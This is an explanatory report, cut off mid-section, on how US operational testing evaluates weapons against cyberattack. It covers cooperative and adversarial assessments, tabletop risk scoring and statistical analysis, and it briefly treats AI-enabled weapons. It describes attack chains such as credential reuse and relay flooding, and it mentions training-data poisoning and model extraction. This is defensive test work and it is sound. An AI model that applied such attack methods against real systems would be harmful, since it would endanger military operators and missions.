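# Cyber Adversarial Assessments in US Operational Weapons Testing and Their Extension to AI-Enabled Weapons

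## What operational testing is and how cyber testing became part of it

A cyber adversarial assessment is a test in which an authorized team, acting as an enemy, attacks a US weapon system through its networks, data links and software while a military unit uses that system on a mission. It normally follows a cooperative assessment, in which testers look for weaknesses openly and with the help of the people who run the system. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), an independent office inside the Pentagon, expects weapons under its oversight to go through both. The two assessments belong to operational testing, the stage at which the US Department of Defense finds out whether equipment works in the hands of the troops who will fight with it. (Since late 2025 the department has called itself the Department of War in its own documents.)

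### The Director's office

Congress passed the legislation founding the Director's office in 1983 and added live fire testing in 1986. The office's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes the purpose as fielding weapons that work in combat, despite competing pressures on the people buying them. Those pressures explain the unusual protections in section 139 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. The President appoints the Director from civilian life, with the Senate's consent and without regard to party, and must give both houses of Congress the reasons for removing one. The Director and staff are independent of every official responsible for acquisition, and the Director may report views to the Secretary of Defense without anyone else's approval. The law also gives the Director access to any department record the work requires and calls for an annual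 report. Amy Henninger now holds the post, and the Director's office announced her swearing-in on March 23, 2026.

The office's main powers over individual weapons come from section 4171, *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*. Nobody may begin operational testing of a major program until the Director has approved the test plan in writing. After testing, the Director reports on whether it was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The department may not move beyond low-rate initial production, the small early batches, until the congressional defense committees have that report exactly as the Secretary received it.

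The law requires the department to wait for the Director's report before beginning full production, but the department may then go ahead even if the Director has judged the weapon ineffective. It may also put a weapon into use before the report exists, in which case the Director must report as soon as practicable.

Programs come under oversight because of their cost, strong interest from Congress or the department, or the critical combat capability they provide. The oversight list held 173 systems at the end of September 2025, according to the Director's office, which approved 87 individual test plans that fiscal year.

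### Developmental, operational and live fire tests

Developmental testing comes first. Contractors and government engineers use it to find design faults while they are still cheap to fix, and the Defense Department's manual *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) describes the pattern as "test-fix-test". Congress limited the Director to giving advice at this stage, which keeps the Director from later evaluating work he or she was responsible for.

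The U.S. Code defines an operational test as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" of a weapon or one of its key components, to determine whether typical military users can fight with it. Congress specified that an assessment based only on computer modeling, simulation or program documents does not satisfy the requirement for an initial operational test. The item tested must represent what the factory will produce or the unit will receive. Follow-on tests come later, when the system, its mission or the threat has changed. The Defense Department's instruction *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) calls for a more dynamic schedule of follow-on tests where software, AI or enemy cyber methods change quickly.

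Live fire testing began as physical testing with real munitions. Under section 4172 of Title 10, realistic survivability testing means firing munitions at a system loaded for combat, including fuel and explosives, to learn how it fails and what happens to the people inside. The same section requires lethality testing of missiles and major munitions against suitable targets. The Secretary may waive full testing if it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, but must then explain to Congress how the department will evaluate the weapon instead.

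The statute's definition still refers to munitions. Department policy has since expanded the scope to "full spectrum" survivability, which includes non-kinetic threats (those that do not physically strike the target), such as cyberattack, jamming, directed energy and chemical weapons. The department cites section 4172 and a provision of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2022 as its authority. A cyberattack on a weapon can therefore count toward both an operational evaluation and a live fire evaluation, and the 2024 instruction allows one test event to serve both.

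### Who plans, runs, pays for and approves a test

The program manager, the official accountable for a weapon's cost, schedule and performance, assembles a working group of testers, users, intelligence staff and technical specialists. If the program is under oversight, the group also includes someone from the Director's office. The group writes a test and evaluation master plan, or an equivalent strategy, which specifies what the tests must establish and what resources they need.

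The operational test agency then designs and runs the individual operational tests. Each military department has such an agency, for example the Army Test and Evaluation Command. These agencies are separate from the program offices and report directly to their service's chief. The manufacturer's employees may take part in the tests only by doing jobs they would do in a real deployment, such as maintaining the system.

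The program pays for the test of its system from its own budget, so a program short of funds has a reason to want a smaller test. The Director's approval is a check on this because it covers the projected funding as well as the plan. For programs under oversight, the Defense Department requires testers to submit the final plan at least 30 days before the test starts and to get the Director's agreement to any later changes. If testers lose or fail to collect required data, the test remains incomplete unless the Director waives the requirement. After the test, the agency and the Director's staff each analyze the results independently.

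Tests approved in advance can still be inadequate. Of 26 system evaluations in fiscal year 2025, the Director's office judged the testing adequate in 16, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. One limitation it found was that cyber testers had not been allowed to test some networks and subsystems.

### Effectiveness, suitability and survivability

The evaluations turn on three terms, which the 2024 instruction defines. A truck-mounted air-defense radar can illustrate all of them.

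*Operational effectiveness* is the degree to which a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions under combat conditions. The radar is effective if its crew can find incoming drones despite enemy jamming, early enough for a missile battery to shoot them down. The definition covers the unit and its equipment together, so a radar that meets its range specification in a laboratory may still be ineffective if its crew cannot read the display under pressure.

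*Operational suitability* is the degree to which the military can deploy the system and keep it working in the field. It depends on reliability, maintenance, safety, training and logistics. The radar would be unsuitable if it broke down every second day and only the manufacturer could repair it, no matter how well it tracked drones when it worked.

*Survivability* is the degree to which the system and its users can withstand an attack and resume the mission. Suppose an intruder loads malicious software through a maintenance laptop and the radar picture freezes. The evaluation has to cover how easily the intruder got in, how much damage followed, how long recovery took, how much capability came back, and whether the crew restored the picture before the next wave of drones arrived.

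One cyberattack can affect all three. An intruder who deletes spare-parts records harms suitability first, and effectiveness only later, when radars sit idle because they lack parts.

In its fiscal year 2025 reports, the Director's office found four of 11 systems effective, three of 13 suitable and six of 12 survivable. In ten of the 28 system reports that year, it lacked the data to fully judge at least one of these qualities. It attributed the survivability failures mainly to cyber vulnerabilities. Over the previous nine years, it had judged 30 percent of evaluated systems survivable. The apparent improvement may mean little, because the numbers are small and the programs are not a random sample of military equipment.

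### Why an authorization to operate is not enough

A military computer system also needs an authorization to operate, which is a responsible official's decision that the risk of running it is acceptable. The official makes that decision through the Risk Management Framework, the department's procedure for selecting security controls, checking that they are in place, and accepting the remaining risk.

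Program offices have long been tempted to treat this as the cyber test. In Pentagon slides from June, Standard (2021) listed excuses that the operational test agencies had collected from programs. One was that the program had done enough testing through the framework or already held an authorization. Others were that the program had inherited its cybersecurity from another system, or that the Director's memorandum was only a recommendation.

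The Director's office had rejected the substitution years before. *Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Cybersecurity in Acquisition Programs* (2014), a memorandum from the office, made the operational cyber test independent of any certification or accreditation, as security approval was then called. Approval depends heavily on whether protections exist and whether the remaining risk is tolerable, while an operational test measures what happens to the mission when an attacker takes on a unit, its administrators and its network defenders.

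The answers can differ in either direction. The radar might have unique user accounts, encrypted links and current patches, but its crew might still believe a false aircraft track that an intruder inserted through a neighboring system authorized by a different official. Or the radar might have a serious flaw that hardly matters in practice because the crew notices the intrusion and switches to a backup within a minute.

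Operational cyber testing overlaps somewhat with security authorization. The 2014 procedures had cooperative testers check a minimum set of controls from the catalog of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body, including many that a security assessor would recognize. The office also wanted an explanation from any program that would reach operational testing without accreditation, so authorization was the expected starting point. Since February 2026, the Defense Department has required cyber developmental testing before every authorization decision. *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace*, from the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, lists authorization and the planning of operational cyber tests as separate uses for the results.

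### From information assurance to two phases

The Director's office first addressed cyber testing under the name "information assurance", an older term for protecting data and the systems that hold them. It issued test procedures in January 2009, clarified them in November 2010 and added another memorandum in February 2013. The guidance from that period described a six-step process.

J. Michael Gilmore, then the Director, replaced the six steps in a memorandum on August 1, 2014. He argued that the cyber threat had become as real as missiles, artillery and electronic warfare, which testers had represented for decades, and he told the operational test agencies to treat it with the same rigor. He divided the work into two assessments. The cooperative assessment would characterize a system's weaknesses in its operational setting. In the adversarial assessment, a red team certified by the National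 Security Agency would imitate a realistic enemy and try to affect the mission.

Gilmore required cyber testing for any system under oversight that could send or receive digital information, even if data reached it only on a USB stick. This covered many weapons that are not usually thought of as computers, such as aircraft and missile launchers, because they also take in mission data and software updates. A system with a two-way connection to an outside network, direct or indirect, needed both phases. For other systems, the test agency would propose a level of testing and the Director's office would decide case by case.

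The office reissued the procedures under the same title (2018) on April 3, 2018, incorporating guidance that had accumulated since the previous version, including the rules for certifying red teams, a 2015 memorandum on cyber economic vulnerability assessments and a Joint Staff guide to cyber survivability requirements. Under companion guidance issued the next month, *Cybersecurity OTE Guidance* (2018), a representative test environment might include maintainers, network defenders, the help desk, training and support documents as well as hardware and software. If testers leave out the help desk, for example, they won't find out whether an attacker could persuade its staff to reset a password.

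In December 2024 the Defense Department replaced the 2018 memorandum with a departmental instruction and five supporting manuals. One manual covers survivability and lethality against the full range of threats, and another covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The change strengthened the requirements for cyber testing. Gilmore had required programs under oversight to follow his procedures and only encouraged the test agencies to apply them to others, but the 2024 instruction applies generally to systems acquired through the department's acquisition system. It also requires network defenders, where a system has them, to take part in operational tests as trained operators. In February 2025 the Director's office issued an interim guidebook on cyber testing for use until joint guidance for developmental and operational testers appeared.

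### What is in force in December 2026

The statutes still apply, and as far as the public record shows, so do the December 2024 instruction and its manuals. The guidebook's status is less clear because the department's new manual on cyber developmental testing took effect on February 25, 2026, and a reader might take it for the joint guidance that was supposed to end the use of the guidebook.

The guidebook probably remains the working guidance for operational cyber tests, although this is an inference from the scope of the newer manual and not from any announcement. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering issued the manual alone, under that office's authority over developmental testing, and left the Director to coordinate related policy. The manual also states that cyber developmental testing does not replace operational or full-spectrum survivability testing.

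The arrangement may not last. In March 2026 Carroll Quade, who was then performing the Director's duties, wrote in the annual report that the office and its partners would "reexamine and overhaul T&E [test and evaluation] policy, guidance, and manuals". Quade wanted operational evaluations to use data from a weapon's whole life, including contractor tests and the Risk Management Framework, and spoke of reducing or even eliminating the barriers between contractor, developmental and operational testing. Under the 2014 principle, evaluators could use authorization data as evidence, but not as a substitute for attacking a working unit. The pledge does not specify whether the new rules will allow that substitution.

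The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported that same month that the two testing offices still planned to revise their policies. The office responsible for the overhaul has less capacity to oversee programs after staff cuts that GAO examined. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported in August that the Pentagon was ending public test reports, which may also make the overhaul's effects harder for outsiders to follow.

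### Weapons that contain a trained model

Some weapons now coming up for testing include a machine-learning component, whose behavior developers derived from data instead of writing it out as rules. The component consists of a model, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, and the software and sensors that feed it. During training, developers give the model examples, such as thousands of images that people have labeled "truck" or "tank", and a program repeatedly adjusts the values to bring the model's answers closer to the labels. In use, the values usually stay fixed, and the model computes an answer for each new camera image with no label to check it against. Training may take place long before a mission, on laboratory computers, so testers who watch only the weapon in the field see the model's answers but not the data that shaped them. Testers also need images that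 were not used in training, because a model can score well on familiar examples and badly on new ones. The Defense Department therefore has program managers appoint a trusted agent to help identify the datasets for independent tests of AI-enabled systems.

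## Working out which cyberattacks would make a mission fail

Any modern weapon, with or without a trained model inside, gives an attacker more ways in than testers have time to try. Every data link, maintenance laptop, supplier and neighboring network is a possible route. *DoD Joint Cyber T&E Policy and Guidance* (Standard and Thomas, 2023), a briefing for the Pentagon's developmental and operational test offices, told programs that exhaustive testing is impossible and that they should concentrate on what matters.

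Programs use a mission-based cyber risk assessment to decide which cyberattacks matter. Analysts start from a military mission, identify the equipment and data it depends on, and work out how an enemy could reach them. A security scanner might rank a flaw by how easily an intruder can exploit it, but the analysts also consider what the unit could no longer do afterwards.

Teams repeat the assessment when the design, the mission or the threat changes. Early rounds can still influence the design, while later ones help teams choose attacks for a particular test. The Defense Department's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024) requires a version that also covers non-cyber risks, to help set the scope of operational and live fire tests. It calls for teams to quantify the risks where possible.

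### From a mission to a ranked list of attacks

The best-documented method is the cyber tabletop exercise, a wargame that uses diagrams and conversation, with no live hacking. The Defense Department's *Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026) illustrates it with a fictional drone unit that must watch a terrorist camp for 24 hours and send video to allied forces in case a particular leader visits.

The team begins by describing the mission. The fictional unit has two working drones, which take turns. Each needs half an hour to reach the camp, watches it for up to six hours and flies home for up to five hours of maintenance. A drone that has a maintenance failure is out of service for 18 hours. The schedule has little slack, and this largely determines which attacks are serious.

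Next, analysts break the mission into critical tasks, such as planning the flight, recording video and relaying it. They trace each task to the functions and data it needs, and then to components, which may be physical (a controller) or logical (a database). Standard and Thomas recommended tracing these dependencies for the component, the system and the whole chain of systems that carries out the mission. Video relay, for example, depends on the camera, the drone's storage, the data link and the ground station. It may also depend on a laptop that maintainers connect only between flights.

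The team then looks for attack paths to those components. It uses a map of the attack surface (the points an intruder could reach), intelligence about the enemy, known flaws, earlier test results and the incident response plan. The Defense Department's manual on cyber developmental testing requires at least these inputs. Under the manual, planners should also consider poisoned training data and model extraction for systems that use AI. People playing the enemy work out how they would gain access, move between components and cause an effect. One path might run from a supplier's infected update to the maintenance laptop, then to the drone's storage, and end with altered video.

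Each attack that causes an effect gets a consequence score, typically from 1 to 5. On the department's illustrative scale, a delay of less than five minutes scores 1, meaning the unit is still fully capable of its mission, and a delay of more than two and a half hours scores 5, meaning the unit cannot do the mission. The scale has separate columns for lost functions and lost data.

In the fictional schedule, for example, suppose an intruder makes one drone report a false fault and the crew grounds it for 18 hours. The other drone still has to come home after watching for six hours. It needs half an hour to fly each way and five hours of maintenance, so the camp could go unwatched for six hours, and the attack scores 5. If the unit had a third working drone, the same attack might score only 1.

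The likelihood score also runs from 1 to 5. It usually reflects how much effort an attack would take and how likely it would be to work if tried, not how likely an enemy is to try it. The department chose this approach because it wants to know what an enemy could hit, regardless of what analysts believe a particular enemy is planning. Intelligence staff can adjust the score if they have good information about intent.

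The team plots the attacks on a grid by likelihood and consequence, and recommends that the program test, accept, mitigate or further analyze each one. In the drone example, the team recommends testing whether malware on a maintenance laptop could alter stored surveillance data, protecting against false GPS signals without waiting for a test, and further analyzing whether an intruder could move from the onboard computer to the navigation system.

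Testing each selected attack requires people and equipment. For the laptop attack, testers would need a representative laptop and drone, malware they can safely remove, and operators who can judge whether they would have noticed the altered video. The department therefore requires the test strategy to budget for both the assessment and tests of its findings. The strategy must also identify scarce cyber test teams and any laboratories or networks that take a long time to arrange. If planners leave this too late, they may lack the people or equipment to test the highest-priority attack.

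### Who takes part, and the alternatives to a tabletop

A tabletop has three teams. The control team organizes the exercise and approves the scoring methods. Its leader often comes from the program, for example the lead systems engineer. The operational team includes operators, maintainers, network defenders and engineers who know the design. The opposing team, usually four to eight people experienced in attacking and defending networks, invents the attacks.

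During the exercise, the opposing team presents an attack and the operational team explains what it would notice and do. An operator might point out that the crew checks the drone's position against a second source, so feeding the drone a false position would be less likely to work. Someone who knows only the network diagram would probably miss this. The department considers the opposing team's leader the most important person in the exercise, partly because the leader has to explain attacks in terms that operators understand.

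Preparing for a tabletop exercise typically takes one to two months, and a sample agenda allows three days for the exercise itself. The analysis takes longer, since an analyst may spend three weeks organizing the notes before the participants hold three three-day meetings, two or three weeks apart. The department still describes the tabletop as cheaper than other methods.

The Air Force's operational test center has its own procedure, which it presented to an industry conference in AME's *USAF Mission-Based Risk Assessment Process for Cyber*. The presenters said organizations could also apply it to business systems. The Air Force uses the results for requirements and engineering as well as risk assessment.

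Analysts can also do much of this work without a wargame. *TARA Methodology Description*, from the nonprofit research organization MITRE, describes a method for assessing cyber threats and choosing countermeasures. Analysts pair it with Crown Jewels Analysis, or another way of assessing mission impact, to find out which assets the mission depends on. This combination suits a program deciding what to protect, while a tabletop exercise more directly produces attack scenarios that a test team can act out.

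Analysts can begin assessing a system's cyber risks from documents alone. For the Defense Department's *Integrating Network Risk Analysis Methodologies into C2BMC System Test*, cybersecurity specialists reviewed papers on the command system for US missile defense and on cyber threats, then used a standard tool to assess the risks. They called the result an initial assessment and expected later ones to bring in experts on the system and on missile defense to refine it. Document reviews can start early and take little of the operators' time, but operators may know about workarounds that are not in any document.

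The Navy's operational test force starts from the tasks of a ship, aircraft or other platform. Its cyber handbook (OPTEVFOR, 2025) covers the selection of critical components for testing and includes a scoring board for the resulting data. The Joint Staff's *Cyber Survivability Endorsement Implementation Guide* is coarser and places a whole system in a risk category based on its mission type, the threat level, its dependence on cyberspace and the impact of losing the system. The category helps to set requirements before a design exists, but testers can't tell from it which attack to try.

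No good public evidence shows which method best predicts the attacks that later succeed in tests. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for the Pentagon, compared the available methods in 2017 and updated the comparison in 2020. The Pentagon has not publicly released either review because some of the military services' methods have limited distribution.

### How testers connect an exploit to a mission effect

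Testers have to connect an exploit, such as gaining control of a relay server, to a mission effect, such as a missile battery firing too late. To do this, they have to establish what the exploit did to the server, what the crew saw, how the crew responded and whether that response saved the mission. In the tabletop procedure, the operational team records the expected operator response and its effect on the mission separately from the technical effect on the system.

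The most direct evidence comes from the performance measures that evaluators already use to judge effectiveness. If they count the targets a unit engages in time, for example, they can compare that count in missions with and without the attack, provided they also record when the attack happened and what the crew did. A well-run comparison can provide evidence that a particular attack reduced a particular unit's performance, but it provides weaker evidence about how the attack would affect a better-trained crew or a different software version.

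When an attack is too dangerous to carry out on a working weapon, testers can use a cyber range, an isolated copy of the relevant computers and networks. The Defense Department requires developmental testers to use ranges in place of live systems when planners identify safety risks, unacceptable mission effects or possible loss of data or function. A range test can show that malicious software disables the relay and how long technicians take to restore it. It provides weaker evidence about the effect on the mission, especially if the usual crew is absent or the copy lacks a neighboring system that would have raised an alarm.

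If testers know that an attack delays target position data by two minutes, they can simulate thousands of engagements to estimate how many targets would escape. Simulating more engagements does not improve the measurement of the delay. If testers measured it only three times, the estimate still depends on those three measurements and on the model's assumptions about how targets move.

Expert judgment is available for nearly every attack, including those that nobody can test. It is usually good enough to separate serious attacks from trivial ones and to decide what to test, but it is a poor basis for a precise claim, such as that an attack would reduce mission success to 32 percent. The department describes testing as the most effective way to settle uncertainty in a tabletop's findings.

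Evaluators often have to combine these kinds of evidence. One team might show on a range that malware disables the relay, while another uses a white card, a simulated event, to tell a crew on a live mission that its relay has failed. Together, the results can help evaluators estimate the effect on the mission. But real malware might make the relay intermittent or slow, which could confuse the crew for much longer than being told clearly that it had failed.

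For financial systems, testers measure the effect of an attack in money. The Director's office addressed this type of test, called a cyber economic vulnerability assessment, in its 2015 memorandum. Suppose an intruder changes the bank details on 200 payments of $4,000 each and the finance staff recover 70 percent of the total. The direct loss is $240,000, not counting the cost of investigating and repairing the system. The attack may also have a military effect if an unpaid supplier stops delivering parts. For tabletop exercises on business systems, the Defense Department suggests using the mission of the units that rely on the system as the scenario.

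### A worked example: attacking a drone's relay

The following mission and its numbers are invented. A drone must detect a vehicle and relay its position to a missile battery, which must then hit the vehicle before it moves away. Without a cyberattack, the drone detects the vehicle with probability 0.90. After a detection, the relay delivers the position in time with probability 0.95. Once the position arrives, the battery engages the vehicle successfully with probability 0.90. The mission fails if any step fails, so the probability of success is:

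0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.77

An intruder now floods the relay with traffic, and the probability of timely delivery falls to 0.40. If nothing else changes, the probability of success becomes:

0.90 × 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.32

The attack on the relay lowers the mission's chance of success by about 45 percentage points. A different attack, which reduced the probability of detection from 0.90 to 0.80, would leave the mission with a 0.68 chance of success. Testers with time for only one of these attacks would learn more about the threat to the mission from the relay attack, even if a scanner rated the other flaw as technically more severe.

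The result depends on the condition "if nothing else changes". Multiplying the probabilities is correct when each one is the probability that a step succeeds, given that the earlier steps succeeded under the same conditions. Programs often have to take the probabilities from separate tests, and they then assume that the steps do not affect each other. That assumption could fail if, for instance, the positions that get through a flooded relay are older than usual. If this reduced the probability of a successful engagement to 0.60, the mission's probability of success would fall to 0.22.

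The crew could also limit the damage. Suppose operators notice the missing positions and read them out over a voice radio, so that half of the failed deliveries get through. The relay step then succeeds with probability 0.70 and the mission with probability 0.57. The mission's chance of success under the same exploit could therefore range from 0.22 to 0.57, depending on facts that testers would not learn by inspecting the relay server alone.

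Testers could try to measure the effect by flying 12 missions without the attack and 12 with it. If 10 succeed without the attack and 5 with it, the success rate has halved, from 83 to 42 percent, and both figures are fairly close to the calculated ones. Testers would still need to check whether the difference could be luck.

Fisher's exact test is a common way to answer that question for small samples. It takes the 15 successes in 24 missions as given and calculates how often chance alone would divide them between the two groups at least this unevenly. The two-sided p-value, which counts uneven splits in either direction, is about 0.09, above the customary 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

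The attack may still have had an effect, because the results are compatible with anything from almost no loss to a loss of about two thirds in absolute terms. A one-sided test, which counts only splits where the attacked missions did worse, gives a p-value of about 0.045. But testers need to choose this test before they see the results, and it cannot detect an unexpected improvement.

More missions would help. If the true success rates were 0.77 and 0.32, a standard approximation suggests that testers would need about 23 missions of each kind, or 46 flights to assess one attack, to have an 80 percent chance of a significant result. Testers can learn more from fewer flights by measuring the relay's delay as well as whether each mission succeeded. But if the drone sends 50 positions on each of 12 flights, testers should not count these as 600 independent trials, because all the positions on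 one flight share the same crew, weather and attack.

### Weak points in the rankings

Tabletop scores are less exact than they look. A consequence score of 4 is not twice as bad as a 2, and attacks with the same score can have very different effects. On the department's illustrative scale, a delay of just over two and a half hours scores 5, the same as a total loss of function. Likelihood scores depend heavily on who is on the opposing team. A specialist in radio links may consider an attack easy that a specialist in office networks would consider impossible.

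Scoring can also be biased. The department warns that the longer the operational team waits to finalize the impact scale, the more likely it is to inflate or deflate scores to match preconceived goals. Program staff often lead the control team and help choose which systems are in scope, so they can influence the result before anyone scores an attack. Requiring written reasons for each score makes bias easier to detect. The tabletop procedure requires an explanation that a tester can follow, not just an entry of "easy" or "moderate".

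The scoring of attack paths can also wrongly treat attacks as independent. The usual spreadsheet lists each attack in its own row, with methods of gaining access on a separate sheet from attacks that cause effects. If an effect is possible only after a difficult break-in listed elsewhere, its likelihood score will be too high unless analysts correct it. The procedure allows this correction but does not require it.

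A team can also underestimate the risk by treating linked barriers as independent. Suppose an intruder needs to get through three barriers and experts give each a 50 percent chance of stopping the attack. The intruder has a one in eight chance of getting through all three if they are independent, but a one in two chance if one stolen password opens them all. One sample recommendation in the department's drone illustration is to accept the risk that fake emails could trick operators into revealing their login credentials. This may be reasonable on its own, but access methods do not get a mission impact score, so a team could accept such a risk without adding up all the attacks that the credentials make possible.

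An attack tree, a diagram of the steps and alternatives that lead to an attacker's goal, can make these connections explicit. *Predicting Cyber Attack Probability using Probabilistic Attack Trees* (2025), published in the journal of the International Test and Evaluation Association, adds probabilities to such trees. A tree is better than separate rows, but someone still has to supply the probabilities and notice when two branches depend on the same password.

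The hardest attack paths to account for are those nobody imagined. Participants in a tabletop aim for a representative set of plausible attacks rather than a complete list. The scope may also leave out systems that belong to someone else, even though an intruder could use them. During the later analysis, participants look for areas they missed, but the department advises them to record these gaps for future work rather than add new attacks. The department is also developing libraries of past attack scenarios for teams to reuse, which should help them remember known attacks but are less likely to help with new ones.

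For this reason, the department requires the assessment to "inform, and not limit" future testing. Plans for developmental tests must also specify how freely testers may move within a system and adapt to what they find. A sensible test schedule would begin with the highest-ranked attacks and leave some time for skilled people to look for others.

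## How the cooperative assessment finds vulnerabilities

A ranked list of attacks is a set of predictions, and the testers may have made it without ever touching the system. In the cooperative assessment, they examine the real equipment to find its weaknesses. The operational test agency leads the work and remains responsible for it even if a specialist team does the hacking.

The testers start out knowing far more about the system than most intruders would. The *Cyber Survivability Test and Evaluation Handbook* (2025), from the Navy test force OPTEVFOR, requires full access to the system and help from engineers whom the program office pays to attend. The system's usual operators and administrators also take part, since an intruder might exploit their habits as easily as a software flaw. *Cybersecurity Operational Test and Evaluation Priorities and Improvements* (2016), a memorandum from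 the Director's office, put their training, behavior and passwords within the scope of every test.

### Documents and preparation

The Navy starts planning a test at least nine months ahead, and sometimes more than a year ahead for a ship or a global communications system. Planners ask for network diagrams, device addresses, data flows, software versions, firewall rules, update procedures and the results of earlier tests. Gathering these takes longer than any other planning task. Sometimes the manufacturer owns the technical information and is not contractually required to share it, which OPTEVFOR warns can limit the test.

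Testers use the documents to understand the design and to check whether the equipment matches them. Under the 2016 memorandum, testers were to confirm that every component was present, switched on and included in the test, and to report any undocumented system as a finding. In the truck-mounted radar, such a system might be a modem that a contractor installed for remote repairs and forgot to remove. The memorandum also called for searching maintenance sites and other published sources for passwords or technical details that an enemy could find.

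About a month before the test, the Navy's red team visits the site to find out where it can plug in, run cables and store classified data. The people there often raise concerns for the first time during this visit.

### From a scan to a working attack

The hands-on work usually begins with automated scans. A scanner contacts each device, identifies its software and settings, and compares them with a database of known flaws. It can check hundreds of devices quickly, but it makes mistakes. It may flag a server because the software has an old version number, even though the manufacturer has already repaired the flaw. It may also miss a serious flaw in software written only for the radar, because nobody has published that flaw.

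Testers therefore validate what the scanner reports. For developmental tests, the Defense Department's *Cybersecurity Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2020) recommends running several scanners, comparing their results and checking by hand to remove false alarms. It also lists validation as a separate activity in the cooperative assessment. Validating the results cannot reveal flaws that every scanner missed.

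Missed flaws are a particular problem in weapons, because ordinary scanners are built for Internet Protocol networks, while many aircraft and vehicles also pass data over simpler internal wiring, such as the MIL-STD-1553 data bus. In 2016 the Director's office called the ability to test attacks through these connections "rudimentary". The Navy's 2025 handbook still gives 1553 work as an example of a task its red team may need outside help with. A short list of findings on an aircraft could therefore mean that the aircraft is well protected or that the team lacked the tools to examine it.

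In a penetration test, the team tries to exploit the flaws, often several in a row. According to the 2020 guidebook, a group of vulnerabilities can give an intruder more access than any one of them. Suppose the radar's maintenance laptop still has its factory password, a file on the laptop contains an administrator's login, and the display server accepts that login from any machine. A scanner might list these as three moderate problems, or miss the file. Together they let someone with the laptop change what the crew sees. OPTEVFOR defines a cyber deficiency as a weakness, or a chain of weaknesses, that lets an enemy affect the mission from a particular foothold.

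Access control checks cover who can log in and what they can do afterwards. Several of the 16 baseline checks in the 2014 procedures concerned accounts: whether administrators close accounts promptly when people leave, whether users have only the privileges they need, and whether anyone has changed the default passwords. Testers also try to crack passwords.

Some weaknesses do not show up on a network. Testers can find an unlocked cabinet or an exposed data port by inspecting the equipment, and they can learn how people really carry out a procedure by interviewing them. The questions OPTEVFOR suggests include whether the device that updates or restores a system is ever connected to the internet, whether it is stored securely, and whether it is wiped before use. An administrator's answers could reveal a route into a radar that has no internet connection of its own.

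The team may also trace the same device back to a supplier. Under the 2020 guidebook, test agencies are to identify risks from the supply chain and from equipment that people plug in, such as maintenance tools and mission loaders, and decide whether to treat them as part of the system. The Director's office did not include a supply chain review among the methods it listed for this phase in 2014. In such a review, testers can check whether the radar verifies the source of an update, but they are unlikely to find out whether an intruder has already broken into the company that writes it.

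### Why the defenders do not fight back

During this phase, network defenders normally record what they notice and how they would have responded, but do not act. If they blocked the testers' computer after the first scan, the team would learn that the defenders were alert but little about the radar. Holding back lets the team examine the weaknesses behind the first barrier.

The defenders' records still have some value. The 2016 memorandum asked testers to assess in both phases whether defenders could detect cyber events. If a scan of the whole network raises no alarm, the program has a problem to fix before the red team arrives. But a written plan to disconnect a server is weak evidence that a defender would do so during a battle, when disconnecting it might blind the crew. Defenders who know the schedule may also watch their screens more closely than usual.

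### The minimum data and the deadline

The minimum data for this phase are now in Appendix C of the 2025 guidebook on operational cyber testing. According to OPTEVFOR, the guidebook incorporates and expands on the 2018 procedures. The 2014 version set out the following core:

- For each vulnerability, testers recorded its nature, a standard severity code, the subsystem affected, and the implications for protecting the system, detecting and reacting to an attack, and restoring service.
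- For each attack technique, they recorded the tools, the starting point, whether it worked, how long it took and how difficult it was.
- For passwords, they recorded how many they tried to crack and how many they cracked. For each cracked password, they noted the privileges it gave, the difficulty of cracking it and the reason it was weak.

The difficulty grades reflected how much training and material support an attacker would need. A low-difficulty technique required no formal training or material support, a medium one required some of each, and a high one required state-of-the-art training and ample support, as a nation state might have. The attacker's starting point matters just as much, because a technique that takes four minutes from the operator's console may be useless to someone outside the base.

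The 2020 guidebook also requires the report to cover failed attempts. Without them, an analyst could not distinguish a route that the radar's defenses blocked from one that nobody tried. The 2016 memorandum required testers to report validated vulnerabilities even if the program had already corrected them. Otherwise, a program could repair flaws during the test and leave no record of them, and evaluators would not know which repairs to check.

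The deadline for delivering the data has become stricter. In 2014 the Director's office asked for the data "in a timely manner". The 2016 memorandum set a limit of 60 days after the test, and the 2018 procedures incorporated that memorandum. The Navy's handbook, which applies the 2025 guidebook, requires delivery as soon as practical and within 30 days of the test event.

Faster delivery gives the Director's staff more time for their own analysis, but the data may arrive before the Navy has finished checking them. A scoring board checks that the team collected everything required and identifies any departures from the plan. OPTEVFOR gives the board 30 days after the data upload to do this for a system and 45 days for a whole platform, such as a ship.

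### Repairing faults and replacing reconnaissance

The cooperative assessment is meant to let the program repair faults before the red team attacks and to give the red team information that a real enemy might spend months or years collecting.

The second purpose has become more prominent. In 2014 the Director's office described the phase as a substitute for reconnaissance "when necessary", for example when the red team had too little opportunity to do its own. The May 2018 guidance dropped that condition and treated reconnaissance information as a normal product of the phase. The Navy now uses the results to write "attacker storyboards", the scenarios its red team acts out in the adversarial assessment.

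The argument for this shortcut is that an enemy may have more time to prepare than a test allows. According to the 2016 memorandum, years of testing had shown that a dedicated enemy, given enough time, can get in with stolen credentials. A red team that spends most of its test looking for a password has little time left to learn what an intruder could do with it. The memorandum told test agencies either to obtain suitable credentials from the system's operators and administrators or extend the schedule so that the red team could find its own.

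Taking this shortcut also means assuming that the enemy's reconnaissance would have succeeded. This is reasonable for a foreign intelligence service with years to prepare, but less so for a small criminal group. Evaluators can partly correct for the assumption if they know what help the testers had. In judging severity, OPTEVFOR considers whether an attack needs special credentials, specialized knowledge of the target or custom software, and which enemy capabilities the testers simulated instead of demonstrating.

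Another risk is that the red team will rely on the cooperative team's findings and miss vulnerabilities that team did not find. The 2016 memorandum therefore required the adversarial assessment to allow the red team to look for new attack routes.

### How long to wait before the attack

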